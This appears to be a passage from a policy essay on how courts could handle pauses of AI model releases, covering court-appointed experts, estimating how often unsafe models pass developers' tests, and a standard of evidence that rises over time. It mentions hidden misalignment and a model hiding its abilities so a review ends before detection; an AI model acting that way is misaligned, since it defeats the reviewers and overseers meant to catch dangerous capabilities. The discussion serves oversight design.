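Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert, whom both sides can question. Judges rarely use it, but it suits disputes over safety claims, because each side's witnesses may describe the same test in opposite ways.

The judge should ask the expert how often an unsafe model would pass the developer's test, because asking whether the model is safe would invite the expert to decide the whole case. One way to estimate this rate is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the test catches it. Anthropic relies partly on experience with such training, and concludes only that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "somewhat unlikely".

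Outside experts already do some of this work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities. A court-appointed expert would answer to the judge instead of the company, and the judge could order the company to provide access.

The expert would still need time, and most qualified people have ties to a developer or to its critics. A judge could appoint two experts with different backgrounds and ask each for a range instead of a single estimate. If both ranges were above the threshold, or both below it, the judge could rule without choosing between them. The judge would have to appoint them early, because experts who arrive in the seventh week of a 60-day pause would be of little use.

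### A standard that rises with time

The cost of a pause grows each day, so the agency should have to show more evidence to keep one in place. If a pause costs $50 million a day and H is $60 billion, the threshold is about 1.2% for a 14-day pause, which costs $0.7 billion. It rises to 4.8% at 60 days and 13% at 180 days.

That increase is smaller than one might expect. Even after six months, the threshold is well below what a court would call likely. The calculation assumes that H stays the same, which is reasonable for publishing weights because a single release does the damage. With a paid service, the harm from misuse also builds up day by day, so a longer pause prevents more of it and the threshold may hardly rise.

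The better reason for a rising standard is that the agency has had time to learn. A judge can excuse thin evidence two days after receiving a safety claim, but not two months later. With the 60-day limit and single 30-day extension suggested earlier, the steps could look like this:

| Length of the pause | What the agency must show |
|---|---|
| First 14 days | A serious question about a named part of the safety claim |
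| Up to 60 days | That part is probably unsupported, and the model has an ability that could cause severe harm |
| Extension to 90 days | New evidence from the review raises a serious question about whether the model is dangerous |

Each step requires a different finding, starting with the easiest to make quickly. The judge could add milestones like those Bray suggests, such as a date by which the agency must finish testing a disputed safeguard. Similarly, OpenAI says that on August 28 it restarted a large training run it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

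The imminent-hazard test for pesticides oddly gives an agency a stronger case for a ban if it works slowly. A rising standard of evidence would also avoid this problem for AI, because an agency that worked slowly would lose its court-ordered pause.

One objection to a time limit is that the worst dangers may take the longest to investigate. If a model hides its abilities well, the pause could end before anyone detects them. To address this, the judge could let the developer release the model only as a service, under continued monitoring, with the weights kept private until the reviewers finish. A developer could also try to delay the review until the pause expires by handing over its records slowly, so days on which it has not complied with an order to produce data should not count toward the limit.
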